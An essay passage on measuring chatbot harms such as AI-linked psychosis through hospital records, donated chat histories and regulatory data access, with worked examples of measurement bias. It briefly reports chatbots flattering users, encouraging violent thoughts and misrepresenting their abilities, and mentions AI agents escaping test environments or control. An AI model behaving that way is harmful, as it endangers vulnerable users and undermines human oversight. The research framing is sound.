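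*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched for patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, then read the notes to discard irrelevant matches. Of the 73 patients who remained, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

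Seventeen of the 28 patients with chatbot-related psychosis were having their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than in the other two groups. The researchers suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. But psychiatrists may also ask more questions about chatbots during a first episode because they are looking harder for a cause.

Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that tended to agree with users too readily. If cases had appeared at a steady rate throughout the study, about 16 would have come after that date. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and more doctors had heard of "AI psychosis". The researchers acknowledge that the timing can't show that GPT-4o caused the increase.

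The 28 cases amount to 0.013% of the patients. Bergson and colleagues write that this converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI's figure is five times as high, and the two are not really comparable. OpenAI's covers one week instead of more than three years, and counts signs in the messages of all kinds of users instead of diagnoses among psychiatric patients. Neither figure estimates how often chatbots cause psychosis.

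### When nobody records the exposure

Both hospital studies could find only patients whose doctors had written something about AI. If a hospital compared patients whose notes mention a chatbot with patients whose notes don't, many people in the second group would also be chatbot users. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health, although some of those surveys questioned only people who already used chatbots.

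Say a chatbot truly doubles the risk of some harm, from 1 to 2 per 1,000 people a year. If half of the supposed non-users also use it, that group's average risk is

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) = 1.5 per 1,000

The measured ratio is then 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33. More generally, if the true ratio is R and a share u of the comparison group uses the chatbot without anyone recording it, the measured ratio is

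R / (1 + u(R − 1))

| Unrecorded users in the comparison group | Measured ratio if the true ratio is 2 | Measured ratio if the true ratio is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 25% | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.09 |

A ratio closer to 1 is also harder to detect. With two groups of equal size, a study needs about 75 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 2, but about 390 to detect a ratio of 1.33.

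A survey of the comparison group could help correct the result. If the hospital measured a ratio of 1.33 and knew that half the comparison group used the chatbot, it could calculate the true ratio of 2. But if the survey were off by up to ten percentage points in either direction, the corrected ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.7.

Doctors' notes can also exaggerate the risk, because doctors are more likely to ask about chatbots once something has gone wrong. Imagine 20,000 patients, half of whom use a harmless chatbot. One percent of each group develops psychosis. Doctors record chatbot use for half of the users who develop psychosis, but for only 5% of the other users.

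| | With psychosis | Without psychosis | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes mention a chatbot | 50 | 495 | 9.2% |
| Notes don't mention one | 150 | 19,305 | 0.8% |

The harmless chatbot appears to multiply the risk by 12. Pharmacy bills don't have this problem, because the pharmacy creates the bill before anyone knows whether the patient will fall ill.

Doctors could avoid much of the error by asking every patient about chatbots and recording the answer as a code. The agendas for the two 2026 meetings of the committee that considers new US diagnosis codes, CDC's *Tentative Agenda March 2026* (2026) and *Tentative Agenda September 2026* (2026), together list codes for the effects of hexane, a solvent, and kratom, a plant-based drug, but none for AI.

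Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that it was far too early to create diagnoses such as "chatbot-induced psychosis", but not too early for doctors to ask patients about chatbots. That is a good reason to wait before coding a new disease, but not to avoid a code that records only that a patient uses a chatbot. Doctors can similarly record that a patient smokes without blaming tobacco for the patient's cough.

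The code would need to include something like a dose. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians, says that a medical note reading "uses ChatGPT" is of little use. Its example of a better note records that the patient uses it one to two hours a day for emotional support and problem solving. But the guide leaves the format to each doctor, so a computer could not easily compare notes from different hospitals. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use AI, adds that patients may admit to using a chatbot but not reveal what they told it.

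### Histories that users donate

A chat history shows what a person told a chatbot, when and for how long, even if no doctor asked about it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited 300 people who obtained their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and donated them for research. The researchers paid $5 for each person's conversations. The histories contained about 825,000 exchanges, and health was the most common topic.

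*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used the same method to collect histories from Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as well. Researchers can also get histories from a commercial supplier. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from Measure Protocol, whose participants agree to share their data and are paid for it. In each case the developer's computers made the original record, but the developer did not choose the researchers or their questions.

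*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what Sentinel does by linking donated histories to a separate measure of health. The study covered 187,093 conversations from 766 people who also completed a standard depression questionnaire. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms devoted 5.7% of their conversations to mental health, compared with 3.1% for the others. In conversations about health, ChatGPT directed the two groups to professional help at almost the same rate (16.9% and 16.0%).

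The study can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone more depressed. Participants answered the questionnaire once, about the previous two weeks, so depression may have led them to use ChatGPT instead of the other way round. Asking the same people again every few months would show which came first, though something else could still have caused both. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, but researchers could compare heavy users with light ones.

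People who donate their chatbot histories are unusual. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers wanted to link ChatGPT histories to records of paid work on Prolific, a site where people take part in studies. Of 2,884 participants in an earlier study, 767 finished it and donated a history, and the researchers obtained data for the follow-up from 425 of those, or 15% of the original group. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who donated their conversations with companion chatbots were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and revealed more about themselves than people who declined. That study adjusted for these differences statistically, but any such adjustment depends on assumptions about why people donate.

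People in a severe crisis may be the least likely to sign up. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) therefore sought out people who said a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group. They analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. In a third of cases where users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts. The logs show in detail how such conversations develop, but with no comparison group they can't show how common the problem is or whether these users would have become deluded anyway. OpenAI helped fund the work with a gift, but the logs came from users and their families.

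Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers and health authorities anonymised data on harmful events, including borderline cases. Those data would be valuable, but the companies would still decide which conversations looked harmful enough to include.

A large panel of volunteers would depend less on developers. In the earlier example, where risk doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000, a study with equal groups would need to follow about 50,000 people for a year to collect 75 cases. That is 65 times as many people as Sehgal and colleagues had, but buying the volunteers' histories at $5 each would cost $250,000, a little over 1% of what the FDA pays each year for Sentinel's operating contract. Recruitment, security and analysis would cost much more. If the volunteers also agreed to share their medical records, researchers could link these to the histories without asking a developer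 to identify its users.

### Records held by businesses, cloud providers and police

Companies that build chatbots into their own services have another set of records. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) separates information about how a developer built a model from information produced by its use, such as operating logs, incidents and complaints. A bank, for example, could check whether customers made more mistaken payments after it introduced an AI assistant. But it would see only its own customers, and it might not want to publish evidence that could help them sue.

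Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many models run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes access to cloud computing and hardware as an important place to monitor who is using computing power and for what. Such monitoring could reveal a large, unexplained AI operation more easily than harm to a single user, such as a teenager's eating disorder. Some cloud providers, including Google, also develop models, so their records aren't necessarily independent of developers.

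*Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes that independent monitors and companies share signals, because the monitors have a mandate to investigate suspicious AI activity but lack the data, while the companies see odd patterns but have no mandate to investigate them. British internet providers must keep traffic records for a year, and the paper also suggests exploring whether anonymised totals from these records could help detect AI systems that have escaped control. These are proposals for research, and even if they work, traffic totals won't show whether a particular user came to harm.

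Fraud and cyberattacks leave records with police, banks and government agencies, independently of AI developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the cyber-incident programmes run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as one of several existing models for reporting harm from AI. But these records rarely identify the AI involved. Someone who loses her savings to a caller using a clone of her grandson's voice can't tell which AI system made it, just as Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agent had attacked it.

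Donated histories would not help with such crimes either, because the criminal uses the AI and the victim might never have opened a chatbot. Investigators would usually need the developer's logs to connect the AI use to the harm.

### Getting at the developers' logs

Developers publish studies based on those logs at a scale no outsider can match. According to Karnam and colleagues, OpenAI reported that about 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population, were using ChatGPT by July 2025. If 0.07% of them show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that is about 560,000 people. The figure is alarming, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it.

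But OpenAI held the data, decided what counted as a sign, ran the analysis and chose which results to release. It also had no comparison group, and some of those people would have been psychotic without ChatGPT. The results also depend heavily on how messages are classified, and software can miss euphemisms for suicide or mistake role-play for a real threat. Moore and colleagues' tool misclassified messages too. On one type, where a chatbot misrepresents its abilities, the tool agreed with human readers only slightly more often than chance. Moore and colleagues published their method, so outsiders could check it.

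From January 2027, the EU will give some outsiders access to data on ChatGPT. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on August 31, 2026, the first time it had done so for a chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

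*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study "systemic risks", which include risks to public health and mental well-being. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, will be entitled only to data already publicly accessible on the service. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using the vetted route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

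This is the nearest thing AI has to Sentinel's legal mandate, but it may not cover the most important conversations. ChatGPT qualified because of its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear whether ordinary chat, which often involves no web search, falls under the same duties. Someone could discuss a conspiracy with ChatGPT every night without triggering a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that regulators could treat chat as a "related system". Research on mental health depends almost entirely on whether regulators accept this argument.

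Even with full access, researchers would have only the exposure half of the data and would still need permission to link users to health records. Each team would also have to apply for its own project, whereas the FDA can send Sentinel's partners one query after another. Developers could instead be required to run an outside researcher's program on their logs and return the totals, as insurers do for Sentinel. The developer would still control the data but would no longer choose the question or method.

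The United States has no similar right of access. Members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Its full title includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting", according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). Even a good law on inspecting a developer's models might do little to help find out what happens to millions of its users.

### What counting users can't reveal

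Much of what governments most want to know about AI concerns what happens before the public is involved, such as whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon or what a developer's agents are doing on its internal network. No hospital or insurer has records of either. Sentinel likewise can't monitor drugs that are not yet on sale. A government that built an AI version of Sentinel would still need independent tests before release and access to developers' internal records.

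The worst harms may also be too rare to count. The rule of three applies to time as well as patients, so if no catastrophe happens in T years, the rate could still be as high as 3/T a year. Five years without a catastrophe are consistent with a rate of one every 20 months. Lowering the limit to one per century would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and a single one could do so much damage that it would be too late to learn from it.

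*Beyond Training* (2026) is more hopeful about the comparison with drugs. It recommends reporting run by regulators as a model for monitoring what AI systems can do once in use, partly because drug surveillance already has to pick out a few severe signals from many minor ones. Regulators could also count precursors, such as agents breaking out of test environments, as the FDA does with mild liver injuries. But doctors know roughly how many mild liver injuries to expect for each death or transplant, and nobody knows the equivalent ratio of escaped agents to catastrophes. A count of escapes can therefore show whether safeguards are getting better or worse, but not how likely a disaster is.

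Speed is a more practical difficulty. Sentinel's data can lag by about six months, and by the time researchers have similar data on a chatbot, its developer may have replaced the model. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* reports that OpenAI had released at least two new versions of ChatGPT since researchers tested it for one assessment. The researchers concluded that peer-reviewed research could not keep up with the current version.

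This is a serious objection to using health records to decide whether a new model is safe enough to stay on the market. It matters less for harms that build up over months, such as dependence on a companion chatbot, because a user may talk to several versions in that time. Old results can also show which features are dangerous. If a model that flatters its users leads to more hospital stays for psychosis, regulators can test its successors for flattery within days.

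Frequent updates even provide a kind of experiment, since millions of people get a new model at once for reasons unrelated to their health. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. With linked health records, researchers could check whether illness among the same users also changed. They would need a comparison group whose model stayed the same, because the number of users and doctors' awareness may have risen at the same time. The comparison would be much stronger if the developer released each update to randomly chosen users first, but the developer would then control part of the study.

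### Where the approach fits

Population records work best for harms that are fairly common, happen to the person using the AI and leave evidence outside the developer's computers. Psychosis, eating disorders and poisoning after bad medical advice all meet these conditions, although not every case reaches a doctor. Fraud meets only some of them, and theft of a model's weights meets none.

Self-harm is probably the best place to start. Hospitals already have codes for it, and Sentinel has used them to study the GLP-1 drugs. Chat histories could fill a gap in that study, because people sometimes tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts they hide from doctors. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts among their 19 users. A consenting user's history could show both the exposure and an early sign of the outcome, months before an insurer received a bill.
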